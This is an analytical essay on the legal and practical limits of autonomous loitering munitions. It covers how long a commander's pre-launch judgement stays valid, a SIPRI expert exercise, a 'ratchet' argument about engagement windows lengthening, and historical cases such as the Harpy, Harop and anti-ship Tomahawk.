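How far ahead a commander can judge depends heavily on the type of target. The law recognises objects as military objectives by their nature, location, purpose or use. *Towards a Two-Tiered Approach to Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bruun, 2024) gives weapons and military headquarters as examples of objectives by nature. A mountain pass can qualify by location, and a building by purpose if there is evidence that the enemy intends to use it for military action. A civilian vehicle qualifies by use while it supports the fighting.

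Attacks on warships are the easiest to judge in advance. A warship that is a military objective when the munition takes off will almost certainly still be one six hours later, and its appearance makes a sensor less likely to confuse it with something civilian. The status of military radars and tanks is nearly as stable.

A requisitioned truck is a military objective only while the army is using it. Suppose that soldiers load it at 06:00, reach the front at 06:40, and hand it back to its owner at 07:00. A commander who watched the loading has good grounds to approve a strike within the next twenty minutes. By 07:30 those grounds are gone, though the truck looks the same. A target profile based on the truck's shape cannot be used to tell who is in the back, and it would also match trucks carrying fleeing families. For such targets, the commander's information can be out of date before even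 a one-hour attack window closes.

People can change status even faster, since a soldier who is wounded or surrenders becomes protected within seconds. The ICRC doubts that any stored profile could cover all the ways this can happen, so it wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, however short the time window is.

A commander needs more than a stable target, however. A radar may remain a lawful target all day but have an ambulance parked beside it for ten minutes. Proportionality depends on who is near the target, so a commander who sends a munition against radars still needs to know about civilian movements throughout the window. The military advantage can also disappear, for instance if the enemy abandons the radar or a ceasefire begins. Restricting autonomous weapons to warships and radars therefore does more to justify long windows at sea than on land, because there are usually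 fewer civilians around a warship.

### Twenty-two experts and one munition

Bruun reports an exercise that tested some of these distinctions. In January 2024, SIPRI brought 22 experts to Stockholm for two days, including government military lawyers and policy advisers from six continents and people from universities, civil society and the ICRC. They first reviewed imaginary weapons as if deciding whether to permit them at all, then discussed which restrictions a particular mission would need.

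One of the weapons was Alpha-100, a loitering munition that attacks tanks and other armoured vehicles. It could search 20 square kilometres for up to two hours without a radio link, and used fixed rules to compare infrared and laser readings with a library of vehicles. Its warhead had a blast effect of only three metres. The organisers then varied how it recognised targets, the targets themselves and the surroundings.

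| Version | Recognition | Accuracy in clear conditions | Targets and place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Fixed rules | 85% | Tanks and armoured vehicles in an unpopulated combat zone |
| Variation 1 | Machine learning | 95% | Tanks between two villages |
| Variation 2 | Machine learning, plus a check for a mounted gun turret | 88% | Tanks and armed pick-up trucks around a highway that civilians normally use |

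In the original scenario, accuracy fell to 65% in cluttered surroundings. In variation 1, the munition would deactivate itself if it detected a civilian object within 20 metres of the target. In variation 2, surveillance drones had seen no civilians on the highway since the war began.

Most of the experts tolerated using the original version against tanks in the empty zone, mainly because a tank's status would stay the same throughout the attack, so the user could make the legal decision further in advance. This supports the ICRC's view that stable targets make early judgement easier. Some wanted further conditions, such as attacking only large, stationary targets of significant military value. A few objected to attacking crewed tanks at all because of the people inside.

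The pick-up trucks divided the group more sharply. More than half said nobody should design or use autonomous weapons against objects that are military only by use. The others thought strict limits on place, duration and scale could make such attacks lawful, depending on the value of the target and the alternatives. All of them wanted much tighter controls than for tanks.

About half the experts rejected machine learning for target recognition even though it raised accuracy from 85% to 95%, because users would understand less about how the weapon reached its result. Most would rule out weapons that keep learning after activation. Many found 85% too low in any setting, while others asked what happened in the remaining 15% of cases. That matters because a munition that misses a tank and crashes in a field is much less dangerous than one that hits a tractor, yet both count equally as errors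 in a single accuracy figure.

Experts who opposed absolute bans often proposed short time windows and small areas to compensate for other uncertainties. Most of the group became uneasy when two things were unpredictable at once, such as whether a target's status would change and whether civilians would appear.

The exercise has a serious gap on duration, though, because every version of the anti-armour munition had the same time limit of two hours and the same area of 20 square kilometres. It did not show whether the experts who accepted two hours would have accepted six, or would have preferred twenty minutes. Two hours is already long for such a small area. At half its top speed of 300 kilometres an hour, and assuming a swath of one kilometre, the munition would cover the area in eight minutes and could pass over it fifteen times in two hours.

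A second imaginary weapon, Beta-100, attacked soldiers in trenches and could search for only twenty minutes, yet the experts split equally over whether to permit it. This suggests that a search window one-sixth as long did not make up for the less stable status of the targets. The comparison is rough because the two weapons also differed in warhead and software. Most of the participants were lawyers specialising in the law of war, so the result may be a poor guide to how commanders would decide.

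### The case for judging in advance

Some states and lawyers think that existing law already deals with these problems. Bruun cites the United Kingdom in 2022 and the United States in 2023 for the view that the law does not require constant human supervision. On this view, users need to be able to exercise judgement about the situation, which they can do before activation by choosing the target profile, the area and the time window.

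Several experts in Stockholm defended this position. They pointed out that existing practice does not require a soldier to keep checking whether an enemy has surrendered until the instant of impact, so the law already tolerates some delay. They also stressed that the user, not the weapon, makes the assessment, at the moment of activation. Even so, they wanted very strict limits on time and area for attacks on people.

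Ordinary weapons such as cruise missiles show that delay alone does not make an attack unlawful. A cruise missile can fly for more than an hour after launch, and its user also has to predict what will be at the target when it lands. But the user of a cruise missile aimed at a barracks knows which building it will hit, and can study that building and its neighbours beforehand. The user of a munition that searches 100 square kilometres has to make the same prediction for every place where a match might appear, so the comparison does not show that an hour of searching is as easy to judge as an hour of flight.

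The United States has also argued that an outright ban on autonomous weapons in populated areas could harm civilians. An army defending a town might have to choose between an accurate autonomous weapon with a small warhead and a cruder weapon with a larger one. This is a good argument against banning a whole class of weapons, but a weaker one for allowing long time windows, because a commander can use an accurate munition in a town for only ten minutes.

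The 2021 SIPRI study describes a view, which it associates with Russia, the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia, among others, that the limits on autonomy are ultimately technical. On this view, a weapon can operate without supervision if programmers can translate the legal tests into reliable indicators for a given place and type of target. Otherwise, a person has to make up for what the software cannot do. Switzerland, Venezuela and a group of states that includes Austria and Brazil hold instead that weighing civilian lives against military advantage requires human value judgements, however good the technology becomes.

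Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac observe that both camps expect the user to foresee whether the weapon could have unlawful effects. The ICRC agrees. It and its critics also agree that the user must make this judgement before activation, since under the ICRC's definition nobody makes one afterwards. The remaining disagreement is about how long the judgement remains valid and who decides when it has expired. According to the 2021 study, states still need to settle, among other things, how much time may pass between activating an autonomous weapon and having to stop it.

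Those who rely on existing law would let the commander set the time window for each attack. This accounts for the differences between a desert and a highway better than a single limit would. It also means the lawful window can grow if the commander's knowledge improves. A reconnaissance drone that watches the roads around the target and can pass on a warning might justify an hour where at most ten minutes was defensible before.

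Longer endurance does not let a commander predict further ahead. If a commander can predict the traffic on a highway for the next hour, a larger fuel tank does not make the second hour more predictable. So even if existing law is enough, the fact that a munition can search for nine hours is no reason to authorise a search of more than one hour.

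## The argument that limits loosen as weapons improve

Even if longer endurance doesn't justify a longer search, commanders may authorise one anyway. According to the ratchet argument, they will, and the engagement window will stay extended after the reason for extending it has gone. The change would be a ratchet because the old limit would not return. Armies loosen many limits in emergencies, and there is little to worry about if they restore them afterwards.

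### What a ratchet is

Economists call the growth of government in wartime a ratchet, after the toothed wheel that turns only one way. *Government Growth*, an entry in the online economics library Econlib, describes how governments undid much of their wartime expansion after each war, but not all of it, so each war left government permanently larger. New York City's rent controls, for example, date from the Second World War.

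For an engagement window, a ratchet requires three things:

1. Some reason, such as an offensive or a spell of jamming, leads commanders to raise the window from W₀ to a longer W₁.
2. The reason ends, and the window settles at W₂, which is still longer than W₀.
3. W₂ is also longer than W*, the window that commanders would have chosen by then if the extension had never happened.

Suppose a window of 20 minutes rises to 120 during a month of jamming and settles at 60 when the jamming stops. Meanwhile, engineers have improved the sensor enough to justify a window of 30 minutes. Although the window came most of the way back down, it is still 40 minutes longer than at the start, with 10 of those minutes due to the sensor and 30 to the ratchet. The third condition is the hardest to check because nobody can observe W* directly.

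Other processes can also take a window from 20 minutes to two hours.

| Process | How the window grows | What happens when the reason ends |
|---|---|---|
| Growth justified each time | Before every extension, somebody checks the place, the targets and the sensor and finds the longer window acceptable | The next check brings the window down |
| Drift | Nobody decides. The default setting is "until the fuel runs out", and the new battery lasts longer | There was no reason to begin with. The window falls when somebody notices and enters a number |
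| Slippery slope | One extension makes the next one more likely | The idea covers only the next step up, so the window may or may not fall |
| Ratchet | In any of the ways above | The window stays longer than it would otherwise have been |

The American law professor Volokh, in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, defines a slippery slope broadly as any case where a decision you might like materially raises the chance that other people will later make one you oppose. In an army, the officer who approves forty minutes for a good reason is often not the one who approves two hours the following year. Volokh points out that even when there is a sensible line between two decisions, it may not hold, because later decision-makers may draw it elsewhere.

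Justified growth and a slippery slope can both have reasons behind them. Rizzo and Whitman note in *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent* that actions in law and public policy usually need a justification, including the ones that lead down a slope. It is therefore better to look at what the justification is about. "The fields will be empty until Thursday" is about the place where the munition will search. "We allowed ninety minutes last month and nothing went wrong" is about the previous decision, and the same reasoning would support a hundred minutes next month just as well.

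The ratchet argument, that limits on autonomous weapons loosen as the weapons improve, has six premises. Some come from research on weapons, and others rely on parallels with legislation and the American space programme.

### 1. Endurance that is paid for gets used

Volokh's example of police cameras shows how a purchase can change what people will approve. Suppose 20% of voters want no cameras, 20% want cameras without face recognition or permanent archives, and 60% want cameras with both. Suppose also that 30% of the people in each of the last two groups think the cameras cost too much. A proposal for the full system would get only 42% of the vote, but a proposal for plain cameras would get 56% because the middle group supports it too. A few years later, the cameras are already installed and face recognition costs nothing extra, so it passes with 60% even though nobody has changed their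 mind about privacy.

Something similar could happen with a munition. An army might buy nine hours of endurance so that operators can watch an area by video and choose targets themselves. Once it owns the aircraft, anyone who wants a nine-hour autonomous search no longer has to justify the price and only has to change a setting. Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts, who study autonomy in weapons, wrote in 2023 that some loitering munitions seem to have a latent ability to strike without human assessment. They expect that, without binding rules, armies may eventually use that ability to gain an advantage.

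However, an army can use a munition's full endurance without lengthening the autonomous window. Suppose a munition can fly for nine hours at 150 kilometres an hour. If its target area is 1,200 kilometres away, it spends eight hours getting there and might have authority to strike only in the ninth. Operators can also use the endurance to watch and wait.

Travel time explains little of the endurance of smaller munitions. Bode and Watts found that anti-personnel loitering munitions had ranges of 5 to 50 kilometres and could stay up for between 15 minutes and six hours. Even at 100 kilometres an hour, a munition would cover 50 kilometres in half an hour, though the longest range and the longest endurance may belong to different models. Supervised waiting is a better explanation, since most manufacturers say an operator must authorise each strike. The premise is therefore too strong. Buyers probably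 do use the endurance, but a person may be watching for much of that time.

### 2. The hardware sets the window, not the commander's foresight

A munition's data sheet lists its endurance, but there is no comparable figure for how long a commander's knowledge of a district will stay accurate. A tired officer who has to fill in a time limit could easily start from the endurance figure and work down.

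Bode and Huelss (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations*, describe how this habit could become a standard. They distinguish fundamental norms, which concern what is morally right, from procedural norms, which concern what works well within an organisation. Procedural norms can emerge without public debate as armed forces develop, test and use weapons, and can then change what people understand the fundamental norms to require. For instance, armed forces might agree that humans must keep control of the use of force, but gradually come to accept in practice that drawing a box on a map and setting a six-hour limit counts as control. In a later book, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Norms*, they argue that air defence systems have already shifted the standard for human control in small steps. This claim concerns the quality of human control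 and does not establish that anyone's time limits have grown.

One reply is that the law already requires commanders to foresee an attack's effects. On the ICRC's reading, a commander who sets the time limit by how long the weapon can stay in the air is breaking the law, and armed forces employ lawyers to prevent this.

But the law gives a legal adviser little help when a commander proposes ninety minutes and the adviser would prefer sixty, since neither can show that the other is wrong. The premise is most plausible for disagreements of this size. A lawyer is much less likely to accept nine hours over a town because the munition can fly for nine hours.

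Comparing the time windows set for the same munition in different places would help to show whether foresight or hardware determines them. If foresight does, the munition should get ten minutes over a town and perhaps three hours over an empty desert. If hardware does, the windows will be similar in both places and will change when a new munition enters service.

### 3. Communications denial removes the chance to renew authority in flight

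With a working link, a commander can authorise twenty minutes and then renew the authority up to 26 times during a nine-hour flight, with a chance to refuse each time. If jamming rules out a link, the commander has to grant all the authority at launch, and must choose between a twenty-minute window, which wastes most of the flight, and a long one that nobody will review.

A commander without a link could instead send several munitions one after another, each with a short window, so that each launch takes the place of a renewal. A munition could also fly back to where the link works so that the commander can decide whether to extend its window.

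These options are available but cost more. Renewal by radio is almost free, while renewal by relaunch loses a munition if the first one destroys itself when its time runs out. Jamming therefore makes short windows more expensive. The expense may be justified for a cheap drone, but less so for an expensive missile.

Renewals are also less useful than they seem if the commander learns nothing new between them. Jamming that cuts off the munition may cut off the reconnaissance drones too. The commander would then mostly be losing information, which a rule requiring short windows would not restore.

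This premise is a good explanation of why windows grow, but it doesn't explain why they would stay long after the jamming stops.

### 4. An extension that causes no visible incident becomes the normal setting

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how NASA came to accept the faults that destroyed the space shuttles Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, a process she calls the normalisation of deviance. On Challenger, the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets eroded, and on Columbia, foam broke off the fuel tank. Engineers had known about both problems for years. They patched the joints with heat-resistant putty, and as Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts, the shuttle kept returning, so NASA came to see the O-ring problem as an acceptable risk.

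According to Vaughan's *System Effects*, warnings about the shuttle were hard to read at the time. Some were mixed, because a flight with damage was followed by one with little or none. Others were weak, because the circumstances seemed too unusual to recur. The rest became routine, and engineers took a familiar pattern of damage as a sign that the shuttle was behaving as expected. Each flight without a disaster set a precedent for the next decision, and newcomers who objected learned that this was how things were done.

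People reviewed the risks before every launch, so this was not drift. NASA's Flight Readiness Review had four tiers and encouraged participants to challenge one another. But because its senior members depended on the project teams for information, they ended up approving the pattern.

The warnings would probably be even weaker with an autonomous munition. The shuttle came back from most flights, so engineers could inspect it. A munition that strikes behind enemy lines without a radio link destroys itself along with any record it carried. Suppose one flight in ten hits something it should not, and the unit that launched it learns of only one in ten of these mistakes. Thirty flights would produce three wrong strikes on average, but there would be a 74% chance that the unit knew of none. An officer could then report thirty flights without an incident and ask for a longer window in good faith.

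The main objection comes from Vaughan's own account. NASA always halted flights to fix problems that were a clear threat, such as a cracked fuel duct in the main engine. It tolerated only the ambiguous problems that the shuttle seemed to survive. A strike on the launching army's own vehicles is more like the cracked duct, because somebody will certainly notice and demand an explanation. So the premise is fairly convincing only for mistakes that the launching side can't see, such as a strike on a distant farm.

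A period without reported mistakes can be evidence for loosening a limit. If observers followed up every strike and found no mistakes in several hundred, a longer window might be reasonable. Volokh describes governments learning from small experiments in the same way, and notes that an early failure can make people more sceptical of going further.

### 5. Armies match their opponents' extensions

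If one side searches for six hours and finds more targets, the other side will want to do the same. *Stepping back from the brink* (2021), an article in favour of regulation, concedes that the military value of autonomy in weapons is "hard to forego" while arms control is in decline. It cites the physicist Jürgen Altmann, who warned in 2004 that if both opponents had autonomous weapons, they would be under strong pressure to attack quickly. Competition has spread these weapons. Bode and Watts report that the number of states producing loitering munitions rose from fewer than 10 in 2017 to nearly 24 by mid-2022.

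None of this is direct evidence about search windows. Altmann was concerned with speed, and an army that fears a fast attack wants to shoot first, which does not require a long search. Opponents also cannot easily tell what window the other side has set. Intelligence officers can estimate a captured munition's endurance, but the time limit is a setting for a particular launch. An army facing a six-hour search may also do better to improve its decoys or air defences than to adopt a six-hour search itself.

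Even if an army can't know what limits its enemy observes, suspicion may lead it to loosen its own. An army that assumes its enemy uses all the endurance it has may feel foolish using a twentieth of its own. Past wars offer some support, and Bode and Huelss (2017) cite unrestricted submarine warfare in the Second World War as a practice that undermined agreed rules. Still, this is the weakest of the six premises, and the argument doesn't need it, because the other five could produce a ratchet inside a single army.

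### 6. Going back costs more than going forward

The argument depends on the premise that windows, once lengthened, are hard to shorten again. Otherwise they would rise and fall with circumstances. One reason to think so is that organisations plan their purchasing and training around a new setting. Suppose an army wants one munition over a district at all times and loses each munition when its window closes. With twenty-minute windows it needs 72 a day, and with two-hour windows it needs 12. If it has spent a year ordering munitions and training crews for 12 launches a day, returning to twenty-minute windows would require 60 more launches a day.

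Officers are also more likely to be blamed for shortening the window than for lengthening it, because they will hear about the launcher that escaped in the twenty-first minute but may never hear about the tractor hit by mistake. Vaughan found that once a decision had worked and others knew about it, people at NASA became committed to it and found it harder to change course, even when new information contradicted it. According to Econlib, expanded government powers tend to survive after a war in statutes and in administrative and court decisions. In an army, the equivalent would be planning tables and training manuals.

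Limits might also loosen through small steps. Volokh argues that people often ignore minor changes because they have limited time, and that opponents of a minor change worry about looking petty or extreme. Thirty-five successive increases of 10% would lengthen a window from twenty minutes to more than nine hours. But an army could shorten its windows by the same small steps, so the size of the steps alone cannot explain why limits would only loosen. Small steps favour whichever side cares more, and officers who want targets may well press harder than those who want caution.

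Time limits are easy to change, which is a difficulty for this premise. A general can order every unit to use a twenty-minute limit from tomorrow morning, and probably would after a bad enough mistake. Loosening a limit can also provoke resistance. Volokh's example is gun registration, which might energise gun owners and make stricter controls less likely. A longer time limit might similarly alert lawyers or allied governments that had paid no attention before.

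NASA's history suggests how limits that are tightened quickly can loosen again. After Challenger the agency set up a new safety office, changed its reviews and hired more safety staff. Budget cuts later reduced that staff and gave contractors more responsibility for safety, and the run of successful flights made the cuts look reasonable. Vaughan says no one can know how much of the decline came from ordinary forgetting, because the White House and Congress also made decisions that undid the reforms. For a munition, the comparable risk is that the general's order holds for a year and then exceptions are added.

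### Commanders who prefer short windows

The strongest objection to this argument is that commanders may restrict autonomous weapons without outside pressure, because they dislike weapons they can't predict and fear hitting their own side.

Armies have practical reasons to keep a munition's attack window short. While a munition is free to strike any tank in a district, the army that launched it can't safely send its own tanks there. A twenty-minute window delays an advance by twenty minutes, but a nine-hour window may delay it until the next day or force it to go round. The same applies to captured vehicles that the army wants to drive home. During a long window, the munition could also hit a wreck that matches its target profile just before a more valuable target appears.

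Bode and Watts concluded in 2023 that armies did not appear to be using loitering munitions as autonomous weapons, even though some models seemed capable of it. That finding is consistent with this reluctance, but also with other explanations, such as communication links that still worked well enough to make autonomy unnecessary, or poor target recognition.

The fear of hitting one's own side is strong near the front line and weaker 100 kilometres behind it or far out at sea, where there may be no friendly forces to hit. Armed forces most need endurance in these distant areas. Restraint based on this fear protects the commander's soldiers but offers no particular protection to farmers or fishing crews. If this motive were the main restraint, windows would be short close to friendly troops and could be very long elsewhere, and an average of the two would hide the difference.

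Commanders' dislike of unpredictable weapons may fade with familiarity. After a hundred launches, they may find a munition predictable because they are used to it, whether or not they know what it hit. Bode and Watts also cite research suggesting that people under stress may trust an automated system's outputs uncritically. So this dislike is a good reason to expect caution when a weapon is new, but a weaker one after several years of use. Caution does not have to last for ever to rule out a ratchet, though, because if commanders shorten a window whenever conditions get worse, the window still depends on their judgement.

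### Endurance and rival causes

Windows can grow for reasons that have little to do with fuel.

| Cause | Why windows grow | What would point to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Endurance | The longer flight makes a longer window seem normal | Units with the new munition extend their windows, while neighbours with the old one do not, though it has fuel to spare |
| Jamming | Nobody can renew authority in flight | Windows grow only in jammed sectors and shrink when the link returns |
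| Scarce operators | Each operator has to look after more munitions | Windows grow when a unit loses trained crews and shrink when replacements arrive |
| Scarce targets | A short search finds nothing | Windows grow when the enemy hides and shrink when it attacks in the open |

A shortage of operators can have a large effect. If each renewal takes an operator two minutes, one person can handle ten munitions on twenty-minute windows, or sixty on two-hour windows. An army that doubles its munitions without training more operators will feel pressure to lengthen the windows, even if the munitions are no better than before.

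Endurance differs from the other three because it sets a ceiling. The window in use is the shorter of the munition's endurance and the window the commander would choose if fuel were unlimited. Suppose the enemy starts hiding its launchers, so the commander wants a four-hour window but has munitions that fly for only two hours. The window will be two hours. When a nine-hour munition arrives, the window rises to four. The longer endurance makes the increase possible, but the commander wants it because the enemy is hiding its launchers.

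Now suppose the commander had been using twenty-minute windows with the two-hour munition. Switching to a nine-hour munition should make no difference, since fuel was never the constraint. If the window rises to ninety minutes while jamming, staffing, targets and the sensor stay the same, then the extra endurance has changed what the commander considers reasonable. This would be much better evidence for the ratchet argument than an increase in a window that the munition's endurance had been limiting.

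Causation can also run the other way. An army that already wants to search for six hours will buy munitions that can fly for six hours and lengthen its search windows soon after the purchase. Comparing the dates would make endurance look like the cause of the longer windows.

### What would confirm or refute a ratchet

Volokh wanted to include case studies of slippery slopes in law but left them out because it is generally very hard to tell whether one legal change caused another. The same problem applies to engagement windows, and it takes two separate observations to overcome it.

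The first prediction is that the authorised window lengthens after endurance rises, other things being equal. The best test would compare units in the same area during the same weeks, some with the old munition and some with the new one. It would need records of the window for each launch, the state of the link, the number of munitions per operator, how common targets were and whether friendly troops were nearby. It would also need the sensor's error rate, because a better sensor can justify a longer window at the same level of risk.

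The second is that the window does not fall when the original reason ends. This can't be tested on endurance alone, because the new engine doesn't go away. The test needs a temporary reason, such as a month of jamming or a shortage of crews that the army later fills. Researchers would also have to allow time for orders to reach units and for commanders to be confident that the jamming would not return. A window that is still long three months after the reason ends is stronger evidence than one that is still long after three days.

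Minutes are the wrong unit for both tests if the sensor or the engine changes. A munition with twice the speed and twice the swath searches four times as much ground in the same time, so someone who recorded only the time limit would wrongly conclude that nothing had loosened.

Several findings would count against a ratchet. Windows might stay at twenty minutes while endurance rises from two hours to nine. They might lengthen in a jammed sector, then return to their old length within weeks of the link coming back. They might also differ far more between a desert and a town than between an old munition and a new one. It would be most persuasive if commanders shortened a window after a long quiet period, without an accident or an order from above, because they had noticed that conditions on the ground had changed. A tightening straight after a publicised accident would count for less, at least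 until it had lasted a few years.

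## Older weapons whose bounds grew, shrank or stayed the same

Nobody can properly run either test for a ratchet on the weapons that armed forces used before 2022, because both tests need the time limit that a commander set for each launch, and armed forces have seldom published those limits. Outsiders do know roughly how long the older weapons could fly, what they could attack and whether an operator could step in, which allows a weaker check. If longer endurance tends to loosen limits, weapons should have needed their operators less as their endurance grew.

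Mines have the longest record, but treaties set time limits for some of them, so they are a poor guide to what commanders do without such limits. Radar-hunting munitions are a better guide because a single Israeli company has been building them for more than thirty years.

### Harpy and Harop

Israel developed the Harpy after the 1982 war in Lebanon, in which its forces suppressed enemy air defences with decoy drones and missiles that home in on radar signals. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) describes how it works. After launch, it follows a programmed route to a loitering area chosen by its operator. There it attacks radars that transmit in preset frequency bands, and nobody has to approve the strike. If the radar shuts down, the munition breaks off its attack and goes back to circling.

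The manufacturer, Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), began work on a successor, the Harop, in the late 1990s and first showed it in 2009. The Harop has a camera and a two-way data link. The operator directs it to a target area, picks a target from the video and can call off the dive, after which the munition can attack again. IAI advertises it as having a human "in-the-loop", meaning that a person approves each strike.

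Autonomy appears to have decreased from the Harpy to the Harop, but sources differ on whether endurance increased. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a SIPRI study (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017), gives two hours for the Harpy and six for the Harop. *Loitering Munitions*, a 2017 guide from the Center for the Study of the Drone at Bard College in New York, gives the same figures. *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue (v.1)*, the data behind Watts and Bode's report (2023), gives nine hours for both.

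| Munition | Boulanin and Verbruggen | Center for the Study of the Drone | Watts and Bode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | 2 hours | 2 hours | 9 hours |
| Harop | 6 hours | 6 hours | 9 hours |
| Harpy NG | 9 hours | 9 hours | Longer than the original, no figure |

The Harpy listed at nine hours is probably not the original model. Watts and Bode took the figure from IAI's website, and in 2016 IAI unveiled the Harpy NG ("next generation"), which both older lists put at nine hours. The company may now be selling the new model under the old name. The two lists, both from 2017, are also not fully independent, since Boulanin and Verbruggen cite the Bard guide. Still, a rise from two hours to six fits the history better than no rise.

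It is much less clear that autonomy fell. According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, the Harop and the Harpy NG each have two modes. An operator supervises one, and in the other the munition finds and strikes targets by itself. The autonomous mode seems to be only for attacks on air defences. Some analysts whom Watts and Bode quote agree that the Harop can home in on radars without human involvement, although the catalogue lists only cameras as its sensors. If these accounts are right, IAI added an operator but kept the munition's ability to attack without one.

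The most likely reason for adding an operator is the type of target. A Harpy can find only a radar that is transmitting, so a crew can avoid it by switching the radar off. A camera can find a silent radar, a missile launcher or a tank, but it also shows everything else on the ground. Boulanin and Verbruggen report that target-recognition software got rapidly worse as surroundings became more cluttered. For a munition with a camera, a person was the most reliable way to tell a tank from a tractor. They also report that users seemed to prefer the supervised mode against high-value targets such as armoured vehicles.

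Azerbaijan used the Harop in April 2016 against Armenian forces in Nagorno-Karabakh, a region that both countries claimed. It reportedly hit six targets in the supervised mode, among them artillery, air defences, a military runway and a bus carrying volunteers to the front. Armenia said the strike on the bus killed seven people. The Center for the Study of the Drone treated the reports as unconfirmed at the time. The Harpy attacks only radars, so it could not have hit the bus. Adding an operator made the Harop's strikes easier to control, but it also allowed a much wider range of targets, including some whose military status can change within an hour.

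Distance also limits the operator's control. The Bard guide gives the Harop a range of 1,000 kilometres, while Watts and Bode give 200. The smaller figure is probably the range of the radio link, because Bode and Watts describe the Harpy's identical figure that way. If so, an operator could supervise the Harop over only the first 200 kilometres, a fifth of its range, unless another aircraft relayed the signal. Beyond that, the commander would face the same choices as when the link is jammed. Extra endurance widens the gap between flight range and link range unless the link improves too.

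The Harpy NG comes closest to what the ratchet argument predicts. It flies more than four times as long as the original, and its seeker picks up a wider band of radar frequencies. If it can't find its assigned target, it can go on to a secondary target or crash in a set area. So the search time, the target profile and the list of permitted targets could all grow together. But IAI developed it because enemies were buying better air defences, and they still have them. Because that reason still holds, nobody can say whether the longer search would outlast it.

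Analysts have called Taiwan's Chien Hsiang a near-copy of the Harpy, though its designers call the likeness coincidental. It can fly for five hours and, if a radar goes silent, circle for another 500 kilometres in case the signal returns. Analysts describe it as a fire-and-forget weapon. It is unclear whether an operator could check its targets, because Bode and Watts say in their report that it has no camera but list one in their catalogue. When they published, Taiwan expected it to enter service after 2025.

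Every newer design of this type of weapon had longer endurance, and the operator's role depended on what other targets the designers wanted the munition to hit.

### The Tomahawk that looked for ships

The US Navy brought an anti-ship version of its Tomahawk cruise missile into service in the early 1980s. It could fly about 250 nautical miles, far over the horizon from the ship or submarine that fired it, so the crew had to rely on somebody else's sighting of the target. The missile then searched around the target's expected position with its own radar and attacked a ship it found there. Boulanin and Verbruggen compare it with modern missiles that search an area for a type of target.

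The missile could fly its full range in about half an hour, but the sighting might be hours old at launch, and the target would have kept moving. The crew had to choose between searching a small area, which the target may have left, and a large one with more traffic. Radar seekers of that period could find a ship much more easily than they could identify it, so the first large echo the missile picked up could be a neutral freighter.

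Naval officers were reportedly reluctant to fire the missile over the horizon. They worried that it might hit a neutral ship, and that a missile fired at an old sighting might find no target and run out of fuel. Both concerns would push a commander to fire only on a recent report, which is a tighter limit than the hardware required. That limit could work without a written Navy rule.

The Navy withdrew the missile in 1994, after keeping it in service for about ten years despite officers' doubts. The Soviet Union had collapsed in 1991, which removed most of the reason for an American ship to attack a fleet hundreds of miles away. The loss of the enemy probably mattered at least as much as the risk to neutral shipping.

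Either way, this is the clearest case against a ratchet among the older weapons. The Navy had accepted an unsupervised search over the horizon for a particular purpose, and that authority ended when the purpose did. The evidence is weaker because the Navy retired the weapon, which is easier than telling crews who still have it to use it more cautiously. Only the latter would show that commanders can narrow a window after widening it.

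Missiles that search for their targets did return, as with the Naval Strike Missile, made by the Norwegian company Kongsberg. It looks for ships inside an area that the operator has assigned. Its target profile is much narrower than a radar echo. Operators turn photographs of ships into silhouettes and three-dimensional heat images, and the missile compares these with what its infrared seeker picks up to identify the class of ship. Before launch, the operator sets where the missile may fly and attack, its altitude and its approach to the target. Armed forces can reprogram these settings for different rules of engagement.

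One of the settings is a minimum time of flight, which stops the missile from attacking too early, perhaps while it is still passing friendly or neutral ships, but does not end the search. The main limits are the zones and the fuel.

Kongsberg, the manufacturer, claims that the missile's chance of accidentally attacking a civilian ship is close to zero. Confirming an error rate that low would take hundreds of test passes without a mistake. Boulanin and Verbruggen could not establish how much control an operator keeps after launch, either for this missile or for the American Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile, which was still in development when they wrote.

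The British Brimstone missile uses the same approach on land. Before launch, the operator must judge whether friendly troops or civilians are in the area. The missile then searches for armoured vehicles and reportedly rejects cars, buses and buildings by their radar image. Like the Harop, the later Dual-Mode version also lets a person pick the target, in this case by pointing a laser at it, but can still search for targets on its own.

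### Munitions that were never fielded

Several armed forces paid for munitions designed to search for their own targets, then cancelled the projects. The table lists those with a usable record, along with a South Korean munition that found no buyer.

| Munition | Planned endurance | End of the programme | Reported reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Rainbow (US) | No figure | 1991 | None specific to it |
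| Taifun, also called TARES (Germany) | 4 hours | 2006 | None specific to it |
| LOCAAS (US) | 30 minutes | 2007, or the early 2000s | Too little human control |
| NLOS-LS (US) | 30 minutes | 2011 | None specific to it |
| Fire Shadow (UK) | 6 hours | 2013 | Immature technology |
| Devil Killer (South Korea) | 4 hours | After 2014 | No customer |

Boulanin and Verbruggen say that technical problems and cost played a part in the American, German and British cancellations, and that a key reason was controversy over letting software choose targets. Their only example is the US Air Force, which was reportedly unwilling to have a weapon it could not control at all times, a claim they take from Barry Watts's 2007 history of guided weapons. The same may well be true of the German munition, but they offer no evidence for that.

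The Center for the Study of the Drone gives the same reason for the end of LOCAAS, a miniature missile with a laser-radar seeker, saying the Air Force judged the lack of human oversight too great a risk. The two accounts differ by several years on when the programme ended. The Air Force had already tried a version with an operator in the loop, which fits the explanation that control was the problem.

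LOCAAS would have searched for half an hour at most. If the Air Force found half an hour without supervision too much, its objection had little to do with endurance. The case is good evidence that armed forces sometimes refuse autonomy without pressure from a treaty. It is weaker evidence for or against a ratchet, because that argument concerns limits that armies loosen once a weapon is in service, and LOCAAS never entered service.

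Fire Shadow could stay in the air for six hours, the longest of the six weapons. The Bard researchers estimate that it cost Britain about $300 million over roughly a decade, and report that the programme ended because officials decided the technology was not ready. Nothing they report suggests that anyone objected to its endurance. South Korea's Devil Killer was ready for production in 2014, according to its maker, but had no orders.

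Germany is unusual in having turned down both kinds of munition. After the Taifun ended, the German army signed a contract with IAI in 2009 for an undisclosed number of Harops, which have an operator and fly for longer. It tested them with a German reconnaissance drone until the end of 2011, then chose not to buy the combined system, as Watts and Bode recount.

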